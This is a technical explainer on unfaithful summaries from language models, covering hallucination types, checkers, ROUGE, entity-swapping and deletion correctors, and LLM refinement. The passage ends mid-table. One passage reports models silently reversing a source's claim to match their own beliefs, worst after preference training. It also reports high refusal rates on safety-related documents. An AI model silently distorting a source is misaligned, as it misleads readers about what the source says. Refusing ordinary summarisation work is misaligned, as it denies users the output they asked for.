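# Correcting Unfaithful Summaries After Generation Versus Training Models to Be Faithful

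## What an unfaithful summary is and how one is detected

Language models now summarise news stories, meetings, clinical trials and customer calls, and some of their summaries contain statements that the original text does not support. Researchers call such content a hallucination, and since about 2019 they have tried to reduce it in two ways. Some methods edit the summary after the model generates it, or pick the best of several drafts. Others train the model to write fewer unsupported statements. Both need a way to tell supported statements from unsupported ones, and no automatic method is fully reliable.

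Take a short news item, invented for the purpose:

> The ferry company cancelled Tuesday's sailing from Oban to Mull after an engine failed. About 140 passengers spent the night in a school hall. The company said sailings will resume on Thursday.

And a summary of it:

> Ferries from Oban, a port on the west coast of Scotland, will resume on Tuesday after an engine failure that injured two passengers.

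"Tuesday" is an intrinsic error. The word appears in the source document (the text that the model summarises), but the summary attaches it to the wrong event and so contradicts the source. The two injured passengers are an extrinsic error, an addition that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The phrase about Scotland is also an addition, but it is true.

A statement is faithful if the source document fully supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. A statement can be either one without the other. The phrase about Scotland is factual but not faithful. If the company had misinformed the reporter and the ferries sailed again on Friday, "will resume on Thursday" would be faithful but false. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations follows *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). That paper defines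 a hallucination as any run of words that the document does not support, but allows paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the text.

Researchers do not agree on whether the phrase about Scotland is a fault. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions acceptable if they are true and make the summary better, as when a sports reporter adds context from knowledge of the game. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that they could improve a summary. But in the 2020 experiments, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Models have improved a great deal since, but a later count gave a similar picture. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used FaithBench, a set of 750 summaries by ten large language models, in which human annotators marked an addition as "benign" if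 world knowledge supported it. By majority label, 84 summaries had nothing worse than a benign addition, while 396 had an unwanted hallucination. FaithBench uses articles on which automatic detectors disagreed, so these proportions do not describe summaries in general. Someone who has only the summary cannot tell the true additions from the false ones, which is a good reason to prefer the strict definition and count both as hallucinations.

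The opposite case, in which the source itself is wrong, matters more now than it did in 2020. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim, which agreed with what models treat as true in one version and conflicted with it in the other. They asked 22 models and training checkpoints to summarise the documents. With a plain prompt, all 22 were less faithful to the conflicting version, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. For one open model, Tulu-3 70B, the gap widened from 4.2 to 31.2 points after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs with one marked as better. On safety-related documents, the DPO-trained model reversed the source's claim without notice in 46.9% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but it is less serious than it looks because the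 measure counts refusals as failures, and refusals are unhelpful but don't mislead readers. On safety-related documents, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases.

### How a model writes a summary

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes, from the source document and the words it has written so far, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary training, developers give the model many documents, each with a reference summary written by a person, and adjust the model's weights to make the reference more probable. The quantity they maximise is

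log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) + …

where x is the source document and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the successive words of the reference summary. No term in this sum depends on whether x supports the word in question. As Maynez and colleagues pointed out, a text can be inconsistent with its source and still have a respectable probability.

The text a model produces also depends on how tokens are chosen from these probabilities. The simplest rule is to take the most probable token every time, but that can lead to a poor sentence. Suppose "Ferries" has a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Sailings" 0.4, while the best second word has a probability of 0.3 after "Ferries" and 0.6 after "Sailings". The simple rule gives a two-word text starting with "Ferries", with a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial texts at every step. With k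 = 2 it keeps both openings and finds the better pair, at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it gives different summaries on different runs. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, found that their conventionally trained summariser needed beam search, since such training optimises each word without regard to what comes later. But beam search favours probable text, so a wider beam will not remove two invented injured passengers if they are a probable detail in a story about a ferry accident.

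Developers can intervene at three points. They can change the weights of the base summariser, the model that writes the summary, so that unsupported statements become less probable. They can leave the weights unchanged, have the model write several candidates, and keep the one that an automatic checker scores highest. Or they can pass the finished summary to a corrector, a second model that edits it. In the ferry example, the corrector would change "Tuesday" to "Thursday" and delete the mention of injured passengers.

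### Why models learn to hallucinate

Much of the unfaithfulness in generated summaries comes from the reference summaries. Much of the early research used XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC news articles that treats the first sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source document. This provided many fluent one-sentence summaries without anyone having to write new ones, but a journalist's opening sentence often contains a name, date or title that the rest of the article does not repeat. For example, the reference summary for an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London gives the year of the election, 2016, which does not appear in the remaining text.

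Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read 500 of these pairs and mark every unsupported span. They found hallucinations in 76.9% of the reference summaries, which leaves 23.1% faithful. The true faithful share may well be lower, because a word counted as unsupported only if all three annotators had marked it. Roit and colleagues repeated the exercise on 100 articles with different raters, who judged 23.6% of the references to be fully supported.

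A model that learns from such data is rewarded for writing "2016" when nothing in the article suggests it, so it learns to add plausible details. The journalist knew the detail, but the model is mostly guessing, and over 90% of its additions are false, whereas those in the references were presumably true. The four summarisers that Maynez and colleagues tested hallucinated in 73.1% to 79.3% of their summaries, close to the references' 76.9%. The pattern held when Roit and colleagues trained T5-XXL, a much larger model, on XSum in the conventional way. Their raters found 27.3% of its summaries fully supported, which is within the margin of error of the references' rate.

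Bad references explain only some of the errors in machine summaries. Intrinsic errors, which misrepresent information in the article, appeared in only 7.4% of the XSum references but in 16.9% to 19.9% of the machine summaries. These errors therefore come largely from the models, and Maynez and colleagues attribute them to weak understanding of the document as a whole. The summariser first trained on a large body of general text had the lowest rate of intrinsic errors.

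The other standard dataset, CNN/DailyMail, pairs some 200,000 news articles with the bullet-point highlights that the two outlets print alongside them. The highlights mostly copy phrases from the article, which is a safe way to be faithful. When Roit and colleagues ran a summariser on CNN/DailyMail articles, 95% of the words in its summaries also occurred in the source, and an automatic checker passed 93% of the summaries. For the same kind of model on XSum, the figures were 69% and 64%. The articles account for only part of this difference, because the first summariser was trained on Reddit posts and the second on XSum itself. The difference between the datasets affects almost every result in this field, since a method has far more errors to remove on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, and most of the XSum errors are additions. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*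 (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) puts the share of machine summaries with factual errors at up to 30%, less than half of what Maynez and colleagues found, but the studies behind the lower figure used CNN/DailyMail.

### ROUGE, and why it punishes faithful summaries

For two decades researchers have scored summaries mainly with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary rather than with the source document. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two summaries share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order.

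One consequence is that a small word can reverse the meaning of a summary while barely changing its score. Huang and colleagues give the example of two sentences about having, and not having, a vacation in Hawaii, which share nearly all their words. The other consequence is worse for anyone building a faithful summariser. When references contain unsupported details, a model that leaves them out loses points, and a model that guesses at them may gain some. Suppose the reference for the ferry story reads "Oban ferry failure injures two passengers", because the journalist had heard about the injuries elsewhere. A faithful summary, "Oban ferry failure strands 140 passengers", shares four of its six words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.67. "Oban ferry failure injures two engineers" is both unsupported by the source and false, but it scores 0.83. In the Goldsmith example, one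 summariser did supply "2016" and matched the reference on that word, but the same sentence described a Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin seeking to become Labour's candidate.

A drop in ROUGE on XSum may mean that the summaries got worse or that they got more faithful, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. Maynez and colleagues measured how well various scores track human judgements of faithfulness, using Spearman's rank correlation, in which 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. ROUGE-1 reached 0.197, while a checker that compares the summary with the source document reached 0.431, which is still only moderate.

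### Four kinds of checker

The oldest way to detect an unfaithful summary is to match facts. In the simplest version, a program lists the names, dates and numbers in the summary and looks each one up in the source. In the ferry summary, it flags "two" and "Scotland", which do not appear in the article, but passes "Tuesday", which appears there in connection with something else. It also cannot catch an exaggeration. In a case that Huang and colleagues discuss, a magnitude-4.8 earthquake became "powerful", which the program would not check because it is not a name, date or number.

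A more careful version extracts whole facts from both texts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (sailings, resume on, Thursday), and compares those. That would catch the wrong day. But the same fact can produce different triples when it is worded differently, as with "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama". Goodrich and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2019, addressed this by allowing only relations from a fixed list, which means the method misses facts whose relations are not on the list.

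An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. A summary can be checked by using the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, then accepting the summary if the probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Many of these models classify the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Contradiction corresponds to intrinsic errors, and neutral to extrinsic ones. "Will resume on Tuesday" contradicts the ferry article, while the claim about injured passengers is neutral.

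The early entailment models were trained on pairs of single sentences, and they performed poorly when the premise was a whole article. They also relied on shared vocabulary, so they tended to pass a summary that used the article's words even if it combined them incorrectly. SummaC, a checker from 2022, compares the summary with the source sentence by sentence and combines the scores. FactCC, from 2020, trains a checker on artificial errors. It takes sentences from news articles, paraphrases some to serve as correct examples, and corrupts others by negating them or swapping a name. MiniCheck, from 2024, similarly trains on errors generated by GPT-4. Such training covers only the kinds of error that researchers thought to simulate, and real summarisers make other kinds too.

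Many correction and training methods rely on entailment models because these models are fast and need no reference summary. However, they can be lenient. The one that Roit and colleagues used accepted 60% of the reference summaries in XSum's training set, whereas human raters told to reject any slight deviation accepted about 24% of a test sample. A summary can also pass without summarizing much, for example by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. Maynez and colleagues therefore advised pairing an entailment score with a reference-based one such as ROUGE.

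In checkers based on question answering, one model reads the summary and writes questions whose answers are names and key phrases in it, for example "When will sailings resume?" A second model answers the same questions from the source document, and the checker compares the two sets of answers. Here, the mismatch between "Tuesday" and "Thursday" reveals the error. A failed question shows which detail is wrong, whereas an entailment score covers the whole text. However, these checkers run two or three models in a row, and each adds its own mistakes.

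In tests by Maynez and colleagues, the question-answering check had a correlation of only 0.044 with human judgement. One summary described Leeds United coming back from 2–0 down to beat Huddersfield. The program generated a question about which team Leeds had beaten, and the source contained the correct answer, so the summary passed even though it included an invented detail. Later versions do better. Roit and colleagues chose Q², which earlier work had found to agree with human raters on XSum more closely than its predecessors.

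The newest kind of checker is a large language model used as a judge. The user gives a general-purpose model the source and the summary and asks whether the source supports the summary. Often the judge first splits the summary into separate claims ("ferries will resume on Tuesday", "the failure injured two passengers") and checks each one. Some benchmarks combine the verdicts of several judges. The judge needs no additional training, and it can explain its decision in words, which a corrector can then use. But the best combination of judge and prompt that Tamber and colleagues compared averaged only 77.4% accuracy across four datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

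FaithJudge prompts a judge model with other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. On the difficult FaithBench summaries, this raised the best accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. Because the method needs those human markings for every article, it suits a fixed benchmark much better than new documents. The disagreement about true additions also affects FaithJudge. Of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition, it rejected 34 and accepted 50.

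### How often current models hallucinate

The best-known ongoing measure of unfaithful summaries is a leaderboard started in 2023 by Vectara, a company that sells AI tools to businesses and employs several of Tamber's co-authors. Vectara has each model summarise a set of articles and reports the percentage of summaries that its own detector marks as unfaithful. The original articles were short, with a median of about 217 words, and eventually became too easy for the models. In August 2025, the best models had rates of 0.6% to 0.8%, according to a copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes software projects.

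In late 2025 Vectara rebuilt the test with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are as dense as a hardware manual. The prompt requires the model to use only the passage, without drawing inferences or adding its own knowledge, so the test applies the strict definition of faithfulness. The detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, regardless of how many errors it contains. Refusals do not count against a model, but the leaderboard lists them separately so that refusing hard articles cannot improve a model's rate unnoticed.

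Rates rose sharply. At the launch, the lowest was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, was at 13.6%. Long and complex articles produced more errors than short and simple ones. All of these models have since had successors, so the figures should be read as the level at the end of 2025. They also come from a single detector, owned by Vectara, which has an interest in the result because it sells both the detector and a Hallucination Corrector that edits unsupported content out of finished text.

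Some of the same models look more faithful in a second study. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) tested them on screenplays, interviews, meetings, everyday chat, and healthcare and customer-service conversations. On faithfulness, GPT-5 scored 96.4 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 96.0 and DeepSeek-R1 95.3. The texts and scoring method differ from Vectara's, so a score of 96.4 is not equivalent to a 3.6% hallucination rate on the leaderboard. GPT-5 was most faithful on meetings (98.2) and least faithful on everyday chat (93.1). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much lower on completeness, at 81.7 and 70.4 overall.

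*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) examined 1,800 summaries of clinical trials that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were still the most common error for all three models, even though none of them is a small summariser trained on the opening sentences of BBC articles.

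## Small models that replace or delete wrong names and numbers

The first correctors appeared in 2020. Until about 2024, most were small models that only corrected summaries, usually built on BERT or BART, two language models that companies had trained on general text and released for others to adapt. Today a developer would more likely prompt a large language model, but parts of the older methods are still used, and their failures show why correction is harder than it looks.

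Nearly all of these correctors focus on entities, the field's word for names, dates, numbers and amounts. A standard program can find entities in a text and label each by type (person, place, date, sum of money), so they are easy to look up and swap. They also account for many errors. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found unsupported named entities in 35.9% of the 500 XSum reference summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, and unsupported numbers in 18.2%.

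### Damaging good summaries to train a corrector

A corrector needs to learn from faulty summaries paired with corrected ones, but hardly anyone had written such pairs. Researchers therefore created them by adding errors to correct summaries. For example, a correct summary of the ferry story might be "Ferries from Oban will resume on Thursday after an engine failure." A program replaces the date with another from the article, producing "Ferries from Oban will resume on Tuesday after an engine failure." The model receives the altered summary and the article, and learns to output the original. After the model has trained on many thousands of these pairs, developers run it on the output of a real summariser, hoping it will correct those mistakes too.

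In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained BART to restore summaries from the CNN/DailyMail dataset that they had deliberately damaged. They swapped a name, number or date for another of the same type from the source, or one pronoun for another. In a story about illness on a cruise ship, for instance, the 100 in "100 passengers and crew members" became 95, the number of sick passengers alone. If s is the original summary, s′ the damaged one and d the source document, training maximises log p(s | s′, d). This is the ordinary training objective for a summariser, except that the model also sees a faulty draft. They damaged 30% of the 287,227 training summaries, to match an earlier estimate of how often summarisers make factual errors, and left the rest intact so that the corrector would also learn when to change nothing.

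The corrector did well on artificial errors, restoring 62% of 5,780 damaged summaries to their exact original wording, although it also altered 26% of the undamaged ones. The more important test used 503 summaries from real summarisation models, which people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The corrector fixed 11 of the 62 unfaithful summaries but spoiled 5 of the 441 faithful ones, so the number of unfaithful summaries fell only from 62 to 56.

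One summary named Valerie Braham as a victim of the January 2015 attacks in Paris, when the victim was her husband Philippe, and the corrector substituted his name. Another article described an attack that killed 147 people, 142 of them students, and left 19 of the injured in critical condition. The summary said all 147 were in critical condition. The corrector changed only the number, from 147 to 19, which produced "19 people, including 142 students". Fixing that sentence required deleting the mention of the students, but no example in the training data had required a deletion.

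### Restricting the corrector to names in the source

A corrector of this kind writes the whole summary again, word by word, so it can change parts that were right or introduce new mistakes. Other teams restricted the model to changing only the entities.

*Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents SpanFact, which blanks out entities in a summary and refills them from the source article. It starts from a BERT model that other researchers had trained to answer reading-comprehension questions by selecting text from a passage. Given "Ferries from Oban will resume on ____", SpanFact computes the probability that the answer starts at each position in the article and the probability that it ends there, then copies the highest-scoring stretch of text into the blank. If it finds no suitable stretch, it restores the original entity.

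Dong and colleagues built two versions. One blanks a single entity at a time and uses the others as context, which works when most of them are right. The other blanks every entity at once and fills the gaps from left to right, so wrong names in the original summary cannot affect its replacements. The one-at-a-time version scored better on CNN/DailyMail, where errors are few, and the all-at-once version generally did better on XSum.

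By Dong and colleagues' count, the labelled summaries that Cao and colleagues had used contain 508 sentences, 62 of them faulty. The one-at-a-time version fixed 18 of the faulty sentences and introduced 3 new errors, while the all-at-once version fixed 16 and introduced 4. Crowd workers compared CNN/DailyMail summaries before and after correction. They mostly saw no difference, but judged the corrected summary more accurate in 29% to 38% of cases and less accurate in 11% to 19%, depending on the summariser and the version.

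The XSum results are harder to believe. For one summariser, one-at-a-time correction raised the score from a question-answering checker from 12.8 to 23.9, but raised the score from FactCC, a checker trained on artificial errors, only from 23.6 to 23.9. The question-answering checker uses the same type of BERT model as SpanFact and was trained on the same kind of questions, so it probably scores SpanFact's choices too highly. Replacing a name can also leave a sentence that makes no sense. In one summary, SpanFact correctly changed "a muslim school" to "a catholic school", but the sentence still said that the school itself refused to wear headscarves.

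*Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduces RFEC, which narrows the search further. For each summary sentence, RFEC retrieves the two article sentences that share the most wording with it and ignores the rest. It then gives every entity in the summary an error score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds 0.5, RFEC compares the entity with every entity in the retrieved sentences and substitutes the best match, if that match also scores above 0.5. RFEC runs several times faster than a BART corrector because it only scores existing entities and doesn't write sentences.

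RFEC handled about 91% of an artificial test set correctly, but it fixed 7 of the 62 real errors and spoiled 2 faithful summaries. A BART corrector with the same training had almost identical results, so the restriction made little difference to accuracy. The artificial test was easy. Half of its summaries contained no error, and the wrong names in the rest came from anywhere in the dataset, so many would not appear in the article. In one real failure, a summary placed an event "on Raymond", using a word from the title of a television series. RFEC flagged the error but could not replace it with the right answer, "the front porch", because the entity-finding program does not count that phrase as an entity.

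### Swapping names and ranking the results

Chen and colleagues generate possible corrections first, then choose among them in a separate step. Their program finds entities in the summary that do not appear in the source and replaces each one, in turn, with every source entity of the same type. If an XSum-style summary says that Ban Ki-moon won a second term as UN secretary-general in 2007, and the article gives several dates but not 2007, the program writes one version for each date in the article. A BART model with an added scoring layer then scores all the versions, including the original, and the program keeps the one with the highest score.

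To train the scorer, Chen and colleagues used only XSum references whose entities all occur in the article, and made wrong versions by swapping in other entities from the same article. If ŷ₊ is the score of the true summary and ŷ₋ that of a damaged one, part of the training loss is

max(0, ŷ₋ − ŷ₊ + γ).

This loss is zero when the true summary scores above the damaged one by at least the margin γ, and it grows as the gap narrows or reverses. The scorer needs this training because the versions differ by only a few words. The team had tried an ordinary entailment model, and it chose badly.

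The method changed 13.3% of the summaries that BART wrote for the XSum test set. In 38.4% of cases the summary had no unsupported entity or the article offered no replacement of the right type. In the remaining 48.3%, the scorer preferred the original. Two expert annotators then read 95 of the changed summaries:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
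| Extrinsic errors | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic errors | 1.7% | 29.1% |

The corrector removed nearly all the extrinsic errors, but new intrinsic errors offset more than two-fifths of that reduction. When the source does not contain the right answer, a swap replaces an unsupported detail with one that the source uses for something else. One summary correctly gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, which the article did not state, and the corrector changed it to 39. Another counted three fugitives, which a reader could work out from the article although it never used the word "three", and the corrector changed the number to two. Such errors may be worse for readers than the originals, because anyone who searches the article for the new number will find it.

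The gain is also smaller when unchanged summaries are included. The faithful share rose by 35.7 points among changed summaries, but these made up only 13.3% of the total, so the overall rise was about 4.7 points. Across all summaries, the method made roughly one in twenty faithful, while intrinsic errors rose by 3.6 points. These figures are rough because the 59.5% is based on only 95 summaries and has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

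Improvements in the summarisers were already making the approach less useful. Chen and colleagues also tested their scorer on summaries from four older systems. It detected 57% to 62% of the hallucinated summaries from the three systems that had learned summarisation from scratch, but 38% of those from the system built on BERT, in part because fewer of that system's errors involved names and numbers.

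### Why artificial errors transfer poorly

Correctors that undo most artificial errors fix between a tenth and a third of real ones. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, sorted both kinds of error by hand to find the reason. In the 100 XSum summaries by BART that they examined, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. Only 14% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries contained any error, and most of those errors were intrinsic errors about events, which arose when the summariser shortened a sentence or merged two. According to one summary, two boys from Delaware were in critical condition at the US Virgin Islands, but they were actually in hospital after a trip there. Every name in the sentence is correct and occurs in the article, so a corrector that swaps names has no wrong name to replace.

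The usual artificial errors contain very little of this. Goyal and Durrett found that those about events came almost entirely from swapped pronouns. Checkers trained on such data performed poorly on real summaries, as the correctors did. The summarisers' errors on XSum and CNN/DailyMail were so different that no single method of generating artificial errors could suit both. Even a checker trained on human labels from XSum did not transfer to CNN/DailyMail.

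XSum poses a further problem because the method relies on the original references being sound, and most of XSum's are not. If a program damages a reference that contains an unsupported year, the corrector learns to restore that year. Chen and colleagues avoided this by discarding references with unsupported entities, which left a smaller and less varied training set.

*Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization via Post-Editing and Language Model Infilling* (Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2022) introduces FactEdit, which instead learns from errors written by a language model. The team first removed phrases from the opening sentences of news articles and trained a BART model to fill the gaps. Then they blanked out a subject, an object or the relation between them in a reference summary and asked the same model for fillers. They skipped the most probable fillers,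 which were often right, and used those ranked fifth to fifteenth. In the ferry summary, this might turn "after an engine failure" into "after a collision", a mistake that no list of swaps would produce. In a manual check of 500 examples, over 90% of the fillers were wrong. The team trained the correction model on about 1.2 million damaged summaries from CNN/DailyMail and 724,000 from XSum, along with intact ones.

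The main result in the paper's abstract, a gain of about 31 points on XSum, is an average across four older summarisers. The share of their summaries that passed a checker by Goyal and Durrett, which tests each grammatical link between two words, rose from 3% to 34%, and the share that passed FactCC rose from 19% to 43%. But when Balachandran and colleagues corrected BART's summaries of the full XSum test set, the pass rate rose only from 20.0% to 20.1% on Goyal and Durrett's checker and from 21.9% to 23.9% on FactCC. On the full CNN/DailyMail test set, BART's scores moved by less than a point, though they rose by more in a smaller benchmark sample. FactEdit may have improved BART's summaries so little because it is itself a BART model.

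The evidence that FactEdit beats the older recipe is also thin. A corrector trained on simple swaps cut the share of BART's XSum summaries that FactCC accepted from 21.9% to 7.0%, but the other checker's scores did not change, so the size of the drop is hard to trust. Two people rated 20 corrected summaries for factuality and gave FactEdit 3.3 out of 5 and the older method 3.1. FactEdit also cannot reliably detect which summaries need correction. It often rewrites correct ones, and its developers recommend first using a checker to select which summaries to correct.

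### Clinical notes and heavier rewriting

Bad references were a worse problem in hospital records. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) used the section of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay as the reference, and all earlier notes as the source. Only 60% of the medical entities in the references appeared in the notes, and by the team's criteria 59% of the reference sentences were unsupported. They developed a model mainly to repair these references before training a summariser on them, but it can also edit finished summaries.

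ReDRESS damages sentences using both word swaps and a language model. A program deletes a stretch of a sentence and swaps some of its medical terms for related ones, and a BART model learns to restore the original. To make this model introduce errors, the developers withhold the original terms and instruct it to make one more swap than the repair requires. The model then writes fluent sentences with plausible but wrong conditions and drugs. A second model, the reviser, learns to turn these back into the original sentence, and its training also lowers the probability it gives to damaged versions.

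The reviser has two settings, one for how much of the draft to keep and one for how much wording to copy from the notes. It writes ten versions of each sentence with different amounts of copying, and a scoring step picks one. Without these settings, it tended to change too little in sentences that were almost entirely unsupported. In one example, a reference said that a patient with a frequent cough had received Robitussin, with and without codeine. The notes mentioned only an occasional cough and treatment with BiPAP, a breathing machine. The revised sentence dropped the drugs, kept the cough and added BiPAP.

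Because copying alone makes a summary more faithful, Adams and colleagues compared sentences with similar amounts of copied text. At most levels of copying, more of the revised sentences than the originals passed an entailment model's check, and far more did after the best revision was selected. That last improvement is partly circular, because the selection used the same kind of entailment score. In these tests the reviser also worked on one sentence at a time, so it could not account for how a change affected the rest of the summary.

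### Deleting instead of replacing

If an article never mentions injured passengers, replacing a word cannot correct a summary's claim that two passengers were injured. The only faithful correction is to remove the claim. *FACTPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) provides rules for such removals, which were designed to clean reference summaries for training but work on any text. A program marks each entity that does not appear in the source and deletes it, along with the words that depend on it grammatically. For example, when it deletes "Lancashire" from "homes in Lancashire", it also deletes "in".

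The rules work well for such phrases but badly for words that a sentence needs. Deleting the unsupported subject of a sentence about the cyclist Becky James left one that began "Won her second Olympic silver". "Cuba urges EU to drop its common position" became "cuba urges to drop its common position". In a set of instructions for people with a stalker, the program deleted the emergency number and left "Call if you think you are in danger." Wan and Bansal also tried replacing an entity with a shorter form from the source, such as "Arteta" for "Mikel Arteta", and deleting it only when the source had no such form.

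*Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing* (Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues, 2022) trains a model called CompEdit to delete entities while keeping the sentence grammatical. The team first trained BART on an existing collection of long sentences paired with shortened versions, teaching it to expand the short version into the long one by adding a given list of entities. They then used this model to add one to three unneeded entities to sound reference summaries. The corrector learned to recover the original summary from the padded one, in which special markers surrounded the entities to remove. On real summaries, a program marks any entity that is missing from the source.

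The methods handled the same faulty sentence differently. BART wrote that oil prices "languished at $28 a barrel for much of the year", while the article gave a price of $37.60. Chen and colleagues' swapping method changed nothing. The reviser put in $37.60 and added a fact about the fall in prices over the year. The deletion rules left "languished at a for much of the year", and CompEdit wrote "languished for much of the year".

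Fabbri and colleagues compared the correctors, some of them in their own versions, on BART's XSum summaries. Entity precision in the table is the percentage of entities in the summaries that also appear in the source. The question-answering score comes from a separate checker, and the grammar score is the percentage of sentences that a classifier finds acceptable.

| Corrector | Summaries edited | Entity precision | Question-answering score | Grammar | ROUGE-1 |
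|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 | 1.96 | 98.8 | 45.2 |
| SpanFact | 41% | 62.0 | 1.95 | 98.8 | 45.1 |
| SpanFact, clean training data | 60% | 74.3 | 1.98 | 98.4 | 43.4 |
| Swapping and ranking | 15% | 64.8 | 1.94 | 98.5 | 44.9 |
| ReDRESS reviser | 62% | 75.4 | 2.17 | 98.8 | 43.3 |
| Deletion rules | 67% | 98.7 | 2.08 | 93.3 | 42.0 |
| CompEdit | 54% | 80.0 | 2.12 | 98.6 | 43.5 |
| ReDRESS, then CompEdit | 73% | 85.1 | 2.22 | 98.7 | 42.3 |

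Entity precision favours deletion by definition, since the rules remove exactly the entities it penalises. It also misses source entities used in the wrong place, an error that swapping tends to introduce. The question-answering score is a better guide, and swapping scores slightly lower on it than no correction. Combining ReDRESS and CompEdit scores highest, because ReDRESS can supply a suitable replacement and CompEdit can remove the errors that remain.

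SpanFact's first row again shows the effect of bad references. When trained on ordinary XSum references, SpanFact edited two-fifths of the summaries with almost no benefit. It did much better when trained only on references without unsupported entities. A summariser trained on that cleaner subset reached an entity precision of 80.4 without a corrector.

All the correctors lowered ROUGE, but for CompEdit the loss seems to come from unsupported entities in the references. When Fabbri and colleagues removed those entities and scored the summaries again, ROUGE-1 was 43.6 both before and after correction. CompEdit left some unsupported entities in the summaries, often common knowledge, such as the names of world leaders. On CNN/DailyMail there was little to correct, since 98.5% of the entities in BART's summaries were in the source.

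Fabbri and colleagues also had people check the combined method on the 503 labelled summaries that Cao and colleagues had used. It reduced the number of unfaithful summaries from 62 to 30, the best result of the group. The corrector of Cao and colleagues left 56, RFEC left 57, and Dong and colleagues' figures for SpanFact imply about 47. Nearly all of the combined method's improvement came from the reviser, because CompEdit acted on only 2.5% of the edited summaries. The summaries came from systems that were already old in 2022.

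A lower count of unfaithful summaries does not show that a corrector repaired the draft. *Reference Matters* (2023), a study of dialogue summaries, points out that a corrector can earn a high faithfulness score by ignoring the draft and writing a different summary. It proposes having people write corrections, then comparing the corrector's edits with theirs for each category of error. This matters most for methods that rewrite heavily, such as the ReDRESS reviser.

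### What is still in use

Few developers would now train a BART model to swap names, but individual steps of these methods remain in use, especially for medical text. Developers now use large language models to corrupt good summaries. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) prompts a model to list its planned edits to a clinical reference summary and then make them, adding and omitting medically important words in equal number, with at most five extra words overall. The edits are meant to introduce mistakes that could lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment, which a random swap would rarely produce.

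A system can also check facts one at a time without a corrector. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2025) splits summaries into short statements and uses logical rules to test them against the patient's record. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, this fact-checker had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82.

CompEdit's practice of marking faulty words before editing them has also lasted, but a language model now does the marking. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives the model a doctor's notes and a summary, and prompts it to tag every erroneous, contradictory or unsupported fact. The model can therefore mark a wrong verb or an invented event as well as a wrong name.

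## Large language models that find errors and rewrite the summary

A large language model can rewrite whole sentences, so unlike the small correctors it can repair a summary that misstates an event even though every name is correct. It also needs no training on damaged summaries, because a developer can describe the task in a prompt. In the simplest approach, the developer gives the model the source document and the summary and asks for a more faithful version. This sometimes makes the summary worse, so most current methods divide the work into stages.

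### Detect, critique, refine

Correction is usually divided into three stages, as Wadhwa and colleagues proposed in 2024. Here is how they apply to the ferry summary, "Ferries from Oban, a port on the west coast of Scotland, will resume on Tuesday after an engine failure that injured two passengers."

| Stage | Input | Output | Output for the ferry summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Source document and one summary sentence | A verdict of faithful or unfaithful, with reasons | Unfaithful |
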